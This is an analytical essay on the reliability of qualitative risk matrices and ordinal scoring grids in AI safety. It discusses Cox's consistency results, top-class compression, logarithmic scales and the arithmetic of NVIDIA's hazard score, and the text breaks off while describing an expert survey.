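# How reliable are qualitative risk matrices for judging AI safety portfolios?

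## What are risk matrices, and where does AI safety use them?

A risk matrix is a table that assigns a risk a level or colour based on judgements of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Cox (2008) observed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that matrices are popular in fields as different as highway construction, terrorism risk analysis and climate change. The risk matrix is the best-known kind of scoring grid, a table in which people rate items on several criteria using words, ticks, colours or small whole numbers.

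AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems, now has several such grids. Companies use ordered risk levels to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Researchers mark which safety methods work against which failures, and funders can score research areas against one another. The grids are quick to fill in and easy to show to a board. It is harder to tell whether they are good enough to decide which research gets money or whether a company releases a model.

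### A small example

Suppose a company is about to release a new model and wants to rate the risk that someone with no laboratory training uses the model's advice to make and release a dangerous pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The company first defines its classes. The boundaries below are illustrative.

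| Likelihood within a year of release | Limited: under 100 deaths | Major: 100 to 10,000 deaths | Catastrophic: over 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely: over 10% | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Possible: 1% to 10% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Unlikely: under 1% | Green | Green | Yellow |

The assessors estimated the chance of such an attack at 1 in 200 and the death toll at 20,000. That puts it in the cell for unlikely, catastrophic risks, which is yellow.

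The colour matters because the company has tied an action to it. Green might mean release under ordinary monitoring, yellow might mean release only with extra safeguards and a named executive's signature, and red might mean no release. The colours also set priorities, so a safety team with ten risks on its list works on the red ones first. Release decisions depend on having the boundaries between colours in the right places, while setting priorities requires the whole order of risks to be right.

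Much of the judgement happens before anyone looks at a colour. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) divides the procedure into five phases, of which the table covers only the third: choosing the factors, rating each one, combining the ratings, ranking the results and deciding.

Nor do the classes need numbers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives three options for the bands:

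- purely qualitative, such as "remote" and "severe";
- semi-quantitative, such as once a year on one site, and a single death;
- fully quantitative, such as a yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

With words alone, two assessors can agree on "remote" while one has 1 in 50 in mind and the other 1 in 50,000.

### Ordinal scales, ratio scales and expected loss

Turning "1 in 200" into "unlikely" changes what people can do with the rating. Krisper explains this with a classification of scales by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. An ordinal scale shows order only: from the ranks in a race one learns who finished ahead of whom, but not by how much. A ratio scale has a true zero and equal units. Weight, distance and probability are all of this kind, so it makes sense to call one risk twice as probable as another, and to multiply. (Interval scales, such as temperature in Celsius,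 sit in between: differences have a meaning, ratios do not.)

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. For the pathogen risk, that is 0.005 × 20,000 = 100 deaths. A second risk, say an AI-assisted attack on hospital computer networks with a 5% chance of causing 2,000 deaths, also has an expected loss of 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 deaths. On the matrix, the attack is possible and major, so it is yellow like the pathogen risk, as it should be, since the expected losses are equal. Designers achieve this by running the colours along the diagonal, so that a lower likelihood offsets a higher severity.

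Once assessors replace the numbers with words such as "unlikely" and "catastrophic", though, nobody can multiply likelihood by severity. Writing 1 and 3 in place of the words does not fix this, because the digits are still only labels.

People can reasonably reject expected loss as the standard for comparing risks. A company might hold that a small chance of 20,000 deaths is worse than a larger chance of 2,000, even at equal expected loss, because a society recovers less easily from the bigger disaster. It could then colour its matrix to match. So some apparent mistakes in a matrix are mistakes only if one accepts expected loss. Still, anyone who prefers another weighting should be able to write it down, and readers can't work it out from the colours alone.

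### From military standards to AI companies

The US Department of Defense issued its first system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. A later revision, *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), had most of the parts of a matrix: four severity categories, from catastrophic to negligible, and six probability levels, from frequent to impossible. The Department thought severity alone would generally be enough early in design, because engineers could still design hazards out, and that probability should be considered for the hazards that remained. Its example of a risk assessment assigned numbers to the categories and levels, combined them mathematically and ranked the results, although ordinal scales do not support such arithmetic. The 1984 revision added a five-by-four table.

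The Department of Defense's later *System Safety* (2012) sorts twenty combinations of severity and probability into four levels: High, Serious, Medium and Low. Before a programme exposes people to a known hazard, an official with the proper authority must accept the risk. If the risk is Serious or High, a representative of the users must also formally agree.

Two details of that standard matter for AI. First, the top severity category starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million, so it includes both an accident that kills one person and a disaster that kills a million. Second, the Department assesses software differently. It calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine, and past data cannot be used to estimate it. The Department therefore replaces likelihood with the degree of control that the program has over hardware, and uses this together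 with severity to set how rigorous the development and testing must be.

According to Cox, Military Standard 882C and the Australian and New Zealand standard AS/NZS 4360 encouraged many organisations and consultants to adopt risk matrices. Cox found little research that rigorously checked whether matrices improve decisions. Moseman (2024), in *Retrospective on the risk matrix, part 1*, searched historical work in mathematics, risk and engineering for the matrix's origins and found no testing and no mathematical foundation. Moseman concludes that the matrix is a preference scale, like those common in questionnaires, that moved into engineering. Matrices are popular because, as Wall (2011) remarks in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, they are easy to use and intuitively appealing, and their defenders often present them as the only approach available.

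*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) made the fullest early case for using risk matrices in AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and AGI companies are firms that aim to build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques common in industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. They strongly recommended three: risk matrices, systematic classifications of risks, and the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires and a coordinator collates their forecasts.

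Koessler and Schuett acknowledged that while a trillion deaths may clearly be worse than 100 million, it is very hard to weigh either against lasting environmental damage or a public that can no longer tell what is true. An existing matrix for AI risks, by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, included a single death in its catastrophic class, much as the military one did, so they suggested adding a class above it, "global". Where likelihood is too uncertain to rate, they proposed rating vulnerability instead, chiefly by asking whether controls exist and how well they work. The Department of Defense had taken a similar approach to software.

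They also warned that a rating depends on how finely people describe the risk. In the example matrix, a 2% chance of a pathogen attack that kills 20,000 people is red. Splitting that risk into four separate routes to the same attack, each with a 0.5% chance, produces four yellow ratings, although the danger has not changed.

Koessler and Schuett did not think these techniques were sufficient for catastrophic risks from AI. Some companies nevertheless include basic risk matrices in their safety frameworks, according to Bengio and colleagues, who cite a risk assessment document from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Bengio and colleagues also list matrices among the methods of AI risk analysis.

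### Four uses in AI safety

The matrix's original purpose is to rate single risks, as in the pathogen example, where the company wants to know whether it can accept a risk or has to reduce it. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no established mechanism for validating such decisions before release, so the people who choose the colour may also be the only ones who check it.

A different kind of table compares safety methods, with methods as rows and failure scenarios or failure modes as columns. A failure mode is a condition under which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai have made such a table for alignment techniques, which aim to make a model pursue the goals its developers intend. A table like this can help a developer or funder choose a safety portfolio, which is the set of safety methods or research projects they support together. Bengio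 and colleagues call the reasoning behind a portfolio defence-in-depth. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect, but together they cut the risk of infection substantially. Similarly, the hope for AI is that if one safeguard fails, other independent ones will still work. But each cell in the table holds a judgement about only one method, so no single cell can show whether two methods are independent.

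Funders face a related problem when they rank research areas for money. A funder might score each area from 1 to 5 on importance, tractability and neglect by others, then add up the scores. The total may not include likelihood, yet the funder still has to use it to divide the budget. If interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) gets 12 and research on testing models gets 10, the funder can't tell from the scores whether interpretability should get 20% more money, ten times more or no more. Cox described a similar limit of risk matrices, whose categories cannot be used to allocate resources to countermeasures effectively.

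Triggering safeguards is the use that most directly affects what companies do. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These frameworks focus mostly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour. Companies commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger further scrutiny and safeguards (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). Many of the measures are voluntary, though California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to share their risk management practices, and the EU's AI Act imposes documentation requirements.

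A framework's levels, like the colours of a matrix, are ordered classes with actions attached, but the rating starts from what a model can do rather than how likely a harm is. The update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to real-world impact, and that clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk are lacking.

### What "reliable" can mean

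People may mean any of four things when they call a risk matrix reliable, and a matrix can be reliable in one sense but not in another.

They may mean that it tells different risks apart. In the example matrix, a 9% chance of 9,000 deaths and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 20,000 deaths are both yellow, though the expected losses are 810 deaths and 2 deaths. According to Cox, typical matrices also have this problem, and can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%.

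The example matrix also sometimes puts risks in the wrong order, which a coarse grid need not do. It rates a 0.9% chance of 9,000 deaths green, with an expected loss of 81, but rates the risk with an expected loss of 2 yellow, which is higher. Reversals like this are generally worse than ties because they direct the team's attention to the wrong risk, whereas a tie leaves the team to look more closely.

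In psychology and statistics, "reliability" often means roughly that independent raters, or repeated measurements, give the same result. Cox warned that different users of a matrix may obtain opposite ratings of the same quantitative risk. That would be a serious fault in a capability threshold, since the safeguards would then depend on who did the rating. But people trained on the same guidance can also all agree on a wrong answer.

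Developers and funders presumably care most about whether the grid leads to better decisions, and this does not follow from the other three. A matrix with three colours and very poor resolution may be good enough if it is only used to pick out risks that deserve a second look. Even a precise and consistent matrix is useless if the company releases the model whatever the colour. Decision quality is also the hardest of the four to test, because catastrophic harms are rare and nobody can observe what would have happened under a different rating. Whether a grid improves decisions also depends on what it is compared with. It might well beat an unstructured discussion and lose to a careful numerical estimate, and some of the disagreement over matrices probably arises because some people compare them with the first and others with the second.

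## How much does a matrix lose when it sorts risks into cells?

Cox supposed that every risk has a true likelihood and a true severity, then worked out how often the matrix's colours agree with them. Both quantities run from 0 to 1, and the size of a risk is its expected loss, according to *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, an Eight to Late blog post that goes through the proof.

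The smallest matrix has two classes on each axis, with the cut at 0.5. The low-low cell is green, the high-high cell is red and the other two are yellow. Suppose that risks spread evenly over the whole square and someone draws two of them at random:

- In 12.5% of pairs, one risk is red and the other green. A red risk always has an expected loss of at least 0.25 and a green one never has more, so the order is certain.
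- In 37.5% of pairs, both risks have the same colour, and choosing the larger one is a coin flip.
- In the other 50%, exactly one risk is yellow and the colours are usually right. A yellow risk turns out smaller than a green one about 17% of the time, and larger than a red one about 2% of the time.

Cox's figure of under 10% for typical matrices is the share of pairs that a matrix orders unambiguously, so it does not mean a 90% error rate. In this small example, the matrix reverses only about 5% of all pairs. More of the loss comes from ties and uncertain orderings.

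*Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith, 2009) found that likelihood ratings in matrices from industry tend to bunch towards the middle, which produces more ties than an even spread would.

Ties can also turn into ranking errors. Krisper retells an example of Cox's in which assessors rate two fuel leaks under Military Standard 882C. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency class, but a single ounce is negligible and 10 pounds is not, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second. The error arises because the top frequency class has no upper limit, so 840 spills a week count the same as one. Spilling 10 pounds at once may do more damage than spilling the same amount in drips, but the matrix can't record how much more.

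### What a consistent colouring requires

Cox then asked how well a matrix could do if its designer chose the colours carefully. He set three conditions, which Eight to Late explains.

The first is weak consistency, which requires every red risk to be larger than every green one. Even this modest requirement rules out many matrices. Risks with the same expected loss lie on a line that slopes downwards, because likelihood has to fall as severity rises. If a red cell and a green cell share an edge, one of these lines crosses that edge, leaving part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. Some green risks are then larger than some red ones, so red and green cells can never share an edge in a weakly consistent matrix.

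A red cell also cannot appear in the bottom row or the left column. The line for a very small expected loss runs close to both axes, so it passes through every cell in that row and column, including the green cell in the corner. A red cell there would include risks smaller than some green ones. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

The second condition, betweenness, is that a small rise in both likelihood and severity must not take a risk straight from green to red. The third, consistent colouring, would ideally give risks with equal expected losses the same colour. No grid can do this, because lines of equal risk are curves and the edges of cells are straight. Cox therefore applied the rule only to red and green, and used yellow for the cells that mix large and small risks.

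Together the three conditions force the whole left column and the whole bottom row to be green, and keep red out of the second column and the second row. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one pattern survives:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium likelihood | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low likelihood | Green | Green | Green |

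A four-by-four matrix also has only one permitted pattern, with four red cells in the top right corner, and Krisper notes that a five-by-five matrix has two. Adding cells helps only modestly. If risks are spread evenly, the colours guarantee which risk is larger in about 12% of pairs in the three-by-three matrix, 22% in the four-by-four and 16% in the five-by-five pattern that Krisper prints.

Practitioners mostly ignore these rules. The petroleum researchers Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel collected 30 oil and gas papers that promoted risk matrices as best practice and showed one in use. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of their work in the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, reports that most of these papers coloured their matrices inconsistently, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

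The matrix for the pathogen risk has the same problem, although its colours follow the familiar diagonal pattern. It rates an 11% chance of 110 deaths red and a 0.9% chance of 9,000 deaths green, even though the expected losses are 12 and 81 deaths respectively. The matrix therefore fails even weak consistency. It also fails betweenness, because it rates a 9.9% chance of 99 deaths green and a 10.1% chance of 101 deaths red. Making the "likely, major" cell yellow would restore weak consistency, because every red risk would then have an expected loss of at least 100 deaths and every green risk at most 100. Betweenness would still fail at another corner, where 1% meets 10,000 deaths.

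Cox's theorem concerns only how a matrix ranks risks. In the permitted three-by-three pattern with evenly spaced classes, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is green, which is consistent because every red risk has a larger expected loss. But if the worst outcome is human extinction and green means "release under ordinary monitoring", the matrix is unacceptable. Even with consistent colours, a company still has to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

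### When likelihood falls as severity rises

Cox's most damaging result comes from dropping the assumption, used so far, that risks are spread evenly over the square. The matrix is still two-by-two, with its colours labelled low, medium and high, but likelihood now always equals 0.75 minus severity. Worse harms are therefore less likely, and every risk lies on one sloping line.

| Severity | Likelihood | Expected loss | Rating |
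|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every risk in the low cell has an expected loss between 0.125 and 0.141, while every risk in a medium cell has an expected loss below 0.125. So whenever the matrix gives two of these risks different ratings, it ranks them in the wrong order. This happens because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, and likelihood and severity are closest to equal in the low cell.

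If severities spread evenly along the line, a third of the risks are rated low and two thirds medium. A random pair has a 44% chance of getting different ratings, and whenever it does, the smaller risk gets the higher rating. A coin flip would pick the larger risk half the time, which is why Cox calls such a matrix "worse than useless".

A company could only partly defend the matrix's ratings by saying that it cares more about severe harms than expected loss implies. Giving severity extra weight moves some of the rare, severe risks, which are rated medium, back above those rated low. But it also moves the common, mild risks, which are rated medium too, further down.

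Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the effect in real data. They took Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 on the frequency of twelve infections and contaminants that blood transfusions can pass on, and scored the severity of each from 10 to 100,000. Severity and frequency were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Even so, the matrix put the real risks in the right order, with every medium risk larger than every low one. It did compress them, as the low class included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. A reversal appeared only after the researchers fitted a curve to the data and generated four extra risks from it. The matrix rated two of these medium, with sizes of 0.21 and 0.5, while it rated a common, mild virus with an estimated size of 10 low.

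That dataset shows that a negative correlation alone isn't enough to make a matrix worse than chance, because the shape of the relationship also matters. It is one small dataset with severities set by judgement, so it doesn't show that reversals are rare.

The frequency and severity of AI risks are probably negatively correlated. Small harms such as fraud and bad advice are common, and we hope the disasters people fear most are rare. Vatanpour and colleagues give a general reason to expect this pattern: people work hardest to prevent the worst hazards, which makes those hazards less frequent. AI developers also concentrate their safeguards on the most severe risks.

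Whether AI risks follow anything like Cox's line is harder to say. Take three invented risks and the matrix from the pathogen example:

- A medical chatbot has a 50% chance of causing 90 deaths. The expected loss is 45 and the rating is yellow.
- An attack on hospital networks has a 0.9% chance of causing 9,000 deaths. The expected loss is 81 and the rating is green.
- A pathogen attack has a 0.1% chance of causing 20,000 deaths. The expected loss is 20 and the rating is yellow.

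This is Cox's pattern, in which the middling risk is the largest but gets the lowest rating. If the pathogen instead killed a billion people, still with a 0.1% chance, its expected loss would rise to a million deaths, but its rating would stay yellow. It would then correctly rank above the hospital attack, but it would share a colour with a chatbot risk over 20,000 times smaller.

If a harm ten times as bad is less than ten times as unlikely, the rarest and largest risks generally have the highest expected losses. A matrix is then more likely to understate these risks than to rank them below middling ones. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe believe AI risks follow this pattern, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check that against. If they are right, compression in the top class is a bigger problem than reversals.

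### The top class

Suppose a company's highest severity class is "over 100 deaths". About 8 billion people are alive, so the class runs from 100 deaths to 8 billion, a factor of 80 million. At a likelihood of 1%, the expected loss is one death at the bottom of the class and 80 million at the top.

This compression is much worse than in the industries where critics first complained about it. JPT gives the example of an oil company matrix whose top class begins at $20 million. The matrix would put a $20 million loss in the same class as a $50 billion one, which is 2,500 times as large and roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP.

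A wide top severity class can mislead anyone who chooses safety work by its effect on the colours. In the pathogen matrix, one project might cut the chance of human extinction from 0.9% to 0.1%. This lowers the expected loss by 64 million deaths, but the risk stays in the yellow "unlikely, catastrophic" cell. A second project might cut the chance of an accident that would kill 11,000 people from 1.1% to 0.9%. This lowers the expected loss by 22 deaths, but the colour changes from red to yellow. A manager who looked only at the matrix would fund the second project.

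Adding a higher class, such as the "global" class Koessler and Schuett proposed, helps only partly. If the new class started at a million deaths, it would still span a factor of 8,000.

The likelihood axis has a similar problem at its lower end, because "under 1%" includes both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion. Expected losses in the "unlikely, catastrophic" cell therefore range from almost nothing to 80 million deaths. Under weak consistency, that cell can't be red because some of the risks in it are tiny, but many of the AI risks that matter most would also go there. The only solution is to divide the cell, because no single colour is right for all the risks in it.

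### Choices that change the answer

Even a designer who avoids all these faults has to make choices that no theory determines, and Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel showed that such choices can change the ranking of risks.

One such choice is where to set the boundaries between classes. The researchers kept the first class on each axis fixed, widened or narrowed the others with a single multiplier, and checked how the ranking of the risks changed. Except when they scored consequences in ascending order, the ranking depended on the multiplier, and a small change in the boundaries could produce a large change in priorities. The pathogen matrix is just as sensitive. The risk of 20,000 deaths at 1 in 200 is yellow because "catastrophic" starts at 10,000 deaths. If the company had chosen 25,000, which is no less reasonable, the same risk would be green and the company could release the model under ordinary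 monitoring.

The direction of the scale can also change which risk ranks first. Most of the 30 papers gave higher scores to worse risks, but five gave them lower scores. Suppose a team scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 6, with higher numbers being worse, and multiplies the two. A risk with a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 5 gets 10, and a risk with 4 and 3 gets 12, so the second takes priority. If the team reverses both scales, the products are still 10 and 12, but the lower product now marks the worse risk, so the first takes priority. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports a drilling example, presented by Bratvold, in which reversing the scale alone changed whether "severe losses" came ahead of preventing a blowout.

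They also borrowed a measure called the lie factor, which measures how far a picture distorts the quantities it represents. A matrix's cells are evenly spaced, even when the losses they represent increase by very different amounts from one cell to the next. None of the 30 papers gave enough numbers for the researchers to calculate the distortion. This seems to me a fair complaint about the papers but weaker evidence about matrices in general, since an organisation could publish the boundaries of its cells, and some do.

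### Logarithmic axes and continuous diagrams

The most useful fix is to use logarithmic classes, where each class is a fixed multiple of the one below it, such as 1 to 10 deaths, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000. Levine (2012) argues in *Improving risk matrices* that these classes separate hazards better when the risks differ enormously in size, as AI risks do. Eight such classes would cover everything from 100 deaths to the whole human population.

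On logarithmic axes, lines of equal risk are straight diagonals, so a designer can give each diagonal of cells its own level. This limits the errors but does not eliminate them. The Ministry of Defence points out that if each class spans a factor of ten, the risks within a single cell can still differ by up to a factor of 100. The next level up starts only ten times higher, so neighbouring levels overlap. A risk can therefore rank one level above another that is up to ten times its size, but never two levels above a larger one, so one complete yellow diagonal between green and red is enough for weak consistency. The pathogen matrix fails because its middle severity class spans a factor of 100 and its middle likelihood class only a factor of ten, so its diagonals do not follow the lines of equal risk.

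Logarithmic classes also loosen the rule against red in the bottom row, because that rule depends on the lowest class reaching zero. If the lowest likelihood class stops at, say, 1 in 100,000, a designer can safely colour the extinction end of the row red. But somebody then has to judge whether a catastrophe is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and people are poor at this. Wall cites research in which people treated probabilities below about 5% as if they were zero.

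Readers also struggle with logarithmic axes. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of professional ecologists in which 93% correctly read graphs with ordinary axes but only 56% correctly read graphs with logarithmic ones. In the paper's own experiments, which had 2,699 participants in all, participants understood the matrices better when the labels showed how fast the classes grew. If each class stands for five times the one before, for example, the labels would be 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. This change is easy, and there is little reason not to make it.

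Nijs Jan Duijm, a Danish risk researcher, went further in a 2015 review of the criticisms. *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2016) summarises his advice as using logarithmic scales, ensuring that the colour never improves as likelihood or severity rises, and replacing the cells with a continuous diagram. The colour rule removes only the crudest mistakes; the pathogen matrix satisfies it and still fails weak consistency. The continuous diagram fixes much more because it plots each risk as a point at its estimated likelihood and severity, with no classes to compress the range and no boundaries to reverse the order. But it requires numbers, and a company that has them could also simply multiply likelihood by severity.

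Duijm also suggests drawing a box around each point to show how uncertain the estimate is, and this is probably the more valuable suggestion for AI. Suppose the company's experts think the chance of the pathogen attack is between 0.1% and 5%, and that it would kill between 2,000 and 200,000 people. On the pathogen matrix, that box covers four cells and all three colours, but the single yellow rating showed none of this range.

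Goerlandt and Reniers also separate uncertainty about what will happen from weakness in the evidence, and describe diagrams in which larger bubbles mean weaker evidence. Under one scheme, uncertainty is high if any of several conditions holds, such as missing data, disagreement among experts or a poorly understood phenomenon. Most catastrophic AI risks would meet all three, so nearly every bubble would be large. This would not help anyone rank the risks, but it would show a board that the ranking is not settled.

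### Matrices as a way to screen and communicate

Many practitioners would say that most of this criticism is misplaced because a matrix isn't supposed to rank risks precisely. Talbot (2017) makes this case in *What's right with risk matrices?*, drawing on long use of matrices in risk workshops. Talbot also helped build a commercial platform that produces them. On this view, a matrix helps people discuss risks, keeps a workshop on track and shows which risks need attention first. Whether a risk is third or fourth on the list hardly matters, and choosing what to spend money on is the manager's job. Talbot adds that most of the flaws Cox found arise only when people use a matrix on its own.

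This answers some of the objections. Ties are harmless if all the tied risks get a closer look, and reversals among the red risks are harmless for the same reason. Talbot is less convincing in claiming that no tool can correctly compare more than a small fraction of random pairs. If the estimates of likelihood and severity are decent, multiplying them compares nearly all pairs correctly. Talbot has a point when the estimates are very poor, but a matrix doesn't improve them.

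Screening also requires that the risks the team sets aside really are the small ones. A false red takes up some of the team's time, but a false green can mean that nobody looks at the risk again. The 0.9% chance of 9,000 deaths is a false green, and so is every risk rated low on Cox's sloping line. A matrix used only for screening therefore still needs weak consistency, as well as a rule for rare, vast harms that doesn't depend on the colour. The Ministry of Defence similarly recommends using the matrix early on as a coarse sift, which can flag high-consequence issues for more detailed work, but not as the only technique for examining them. An AI company could send every risk in its top severity class for separate analysis, however unlikely the assessors think it is. That would remove most of the danger from compression at the top, because the company would no longer use the colour to decide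 what to do with those risks.

There is less evidence that matrices communicate well than their popularity suggests. Sutherland and colleagues found that matrices were not always better than a short paragraph of text. The Winton Centre's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?* reports a study in which members of the public read about imaginary floods and, using a standard matrix, got only 7 of 18 risk comparisons right. Trained safety staff might do better.

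Training may not fix every problem, however. The Winton Centre also found that colours biased people towards actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people showed this bias most. Such people presumably sit on AI companies' safety teams, where they would choose between a project that moves a risk from red to yellow and one that reduces a risk far more but leaves it in the same cell.

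## What goes wrong when ratings are multiplied, added or averaged?

Many scoring grids give each class a number, so that a team can multiply likelihood by severity, add up several criteria or average the ratings of several experts. The resulting scores can rank a long list of items in seconds. Part of that ranking may come from the numbers the designer happened to pick as labels, even though the scores look like measurements.

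### The relabelling test

Ordinal ratings record only order, so a conclusion drawn from them should stay the same under any relabelling that keeps the order. If it changes, it depends on the choice of labels as well as the order. Stevens (1946) applied the same test to statistics in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, arguing that a statistic suits a scale only if it remains valid under every relabelling the scale allows.

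Multiplying ratings can produce a ranking that depends on how the classes are numbered. Suppose assessors rate two risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity. The first risk gets 4 and 4, and the second gets 5 and 3, so the first ranks higher, with a product of 16 against 15. If the top class is numbered 6 instead of 5, the second ranks higher, with 18 against 16, even though the assessors' judgments haven't changed. Adding has the same problem, because the two risks tie at 8 under the old numbering and the second leads by 9 to 8 under the new one.

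If one risk is at least as high as another on both scales and higher on one, it ranks higher whatever increasing positive numbers the designer assigns to the levels. This holds for 200 of the 300 pairs of different cells in a five-by-five grid. In the other 100, each cell is higher on one scale, so the choice of numbers can put either one first. These are the hard comparisons between a likelier harm and a worse one, where people most want help from a grid.

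A designer who knows what the classes stand for can choose a better way to combine them. If each class stands for ten times the one below, adding the class numbers gives roughly the right order of expected losses, but multiplying them does not. For example, a rare catastrophe might have a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5, and a more common harm a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2. The sums are 6 and 5, which correctly puts the catastrophe first, since its expected loss is about ten times as large. The products are 5 and 6, which puts the smaller risk first. As on Cox's sloping line, multiplication favours moderate risks over rare, severe ones.

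Averages have the same weakness. If three raters give one research area 5, 5 and 1, and give another 4, 4 and 4, the second has the higher mean, by 4 to 3.67. If the top class is labelled 6 instead of 5, the first area leads by 4.33 to 4. The first area has the higher median under either labelling, by 5 to 4 and then by 6 to 4. Stevens accordingly listed the median, but not the mean, among the statistics that suit ordinal data. However, the median doesn't reflect how strongly the third rater disagreed.

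Stevens thought averages often led to useful results and should not be banned, but that they are wrong to the extent that the steps between classes are unequal. How much the arithmetic distorts a result therefore has to be checked case by case.

### NVIDIA's hazard score

The chipmaker NVIDIA has a framework that scores each hazard from 1 to 64. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the version applicable from August 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes it among the frontier policies it compares, though NVIDIA said in the document that it was not developing frontier models. The formula is:

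Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. The other factors have three classes each:

| Factor | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Transient | Intermittent | Permanent |
| Speed of onset | Gradual | Rapid | Instantaneous |
| Detectability | Easily detectable | Hard to detect | Latent faults |
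| Predictability | Localised | Uniform | Random |

The scale is coarser than it looks. The 324 ways to fill in the five factors produce only 36 different scores, and only four of those are above 32 (36, 40, 48 and 64). The framework's example gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49, which no combination of classes produces, although the example is a template and 49 may be a placeholder. After three controls (blocking toxic prompts, limiting how fast users can send requests, and hidden watermarks), the score drops to 5. This drop can't be read as a 90% reduction in risk, because percentages need a ratio scale and these labels don't provide one.

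The score also fails the relabelling test. Take two hazards that are both intermittent, rapid and uniform:

- The first has a high probability and is hard to detect, so it scores 4 × 2 × 2 = 16.
- The second has a medium probability and comes from latent faults, so it scores 3 × 2 × 3 = 18.

The second hazard ranks higher. But NVIDIA's frequency labels rise in equal steps, while the labels for the other four factors double from class to class. If the frequency labels also doubled (1, 2, 4, 8), the first hazard would score 32 and the second 24, reversing their order. The document does not explain why frequency should be treated differently.

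Simkin and colleagues partly anticipate this complaint. They write that the exact quantity of each risk gives little insight, and that the relative level across models and types of risk is far more valuable. Comparing relative levels is a sensible aim, but those levels change with the labels.

A more basic problem is that severity here means duration plus speed of onset, which leaves out how many people are harmed. A car crash that kills one pedestrian causes permanent harm instantly, so its severity is 4. A pandemic also causes permanent harm, but it spreads gradually, so its severity is 2.5. With the other factors equal, the crash scores 60% higher. Better labels would not fix this, because severity would still leave out the number of people harmed, which is what distinguishes a catastrophe from an accident.

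NVIDIA uses a simpler preliminary score, not the 1-to-64 score, to decide who has to approve a model. This score is the highest of three ratings from 1 to 5, for the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy. A model that scores 5, as any frontier model would, needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee. Taking the highest rating passes the relabelling test if a 4 means the same thing on all three scales. A model with one high rating can get the same score as a model with three, but a low rating never cancels out a high one.

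The simpler rule is also easier for outsiders to check, which matters because legislation increasingly treats safety frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A regulator can find out whether a committee approved a model, but would struggle to tell if a remaining risk rated 5 should have been 12.

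### A survey that multiplies importance by tractability

Funders of AI safety research do similar arithmetic when they compare research areas. An early and cautious example is a post that Hendrycks co-wrote for a series on pragmatic AI safety. It gives each area one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability, with a short reason for each rating. Work on making models honest, on making them averse to gaining power and on moral decision-making all gets three dots for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability, so the dots can't rank these three areas. But the post explains each criterion separately, and a reader who disagrees with one rating can see what changing it would affect.

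*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) covered 105 technical research areas in 20 categories. The team, working mainly at or with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, invited 515 researchers to rate the areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded, about one in ten. Respondents picked the categories they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point Likert scale, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5).

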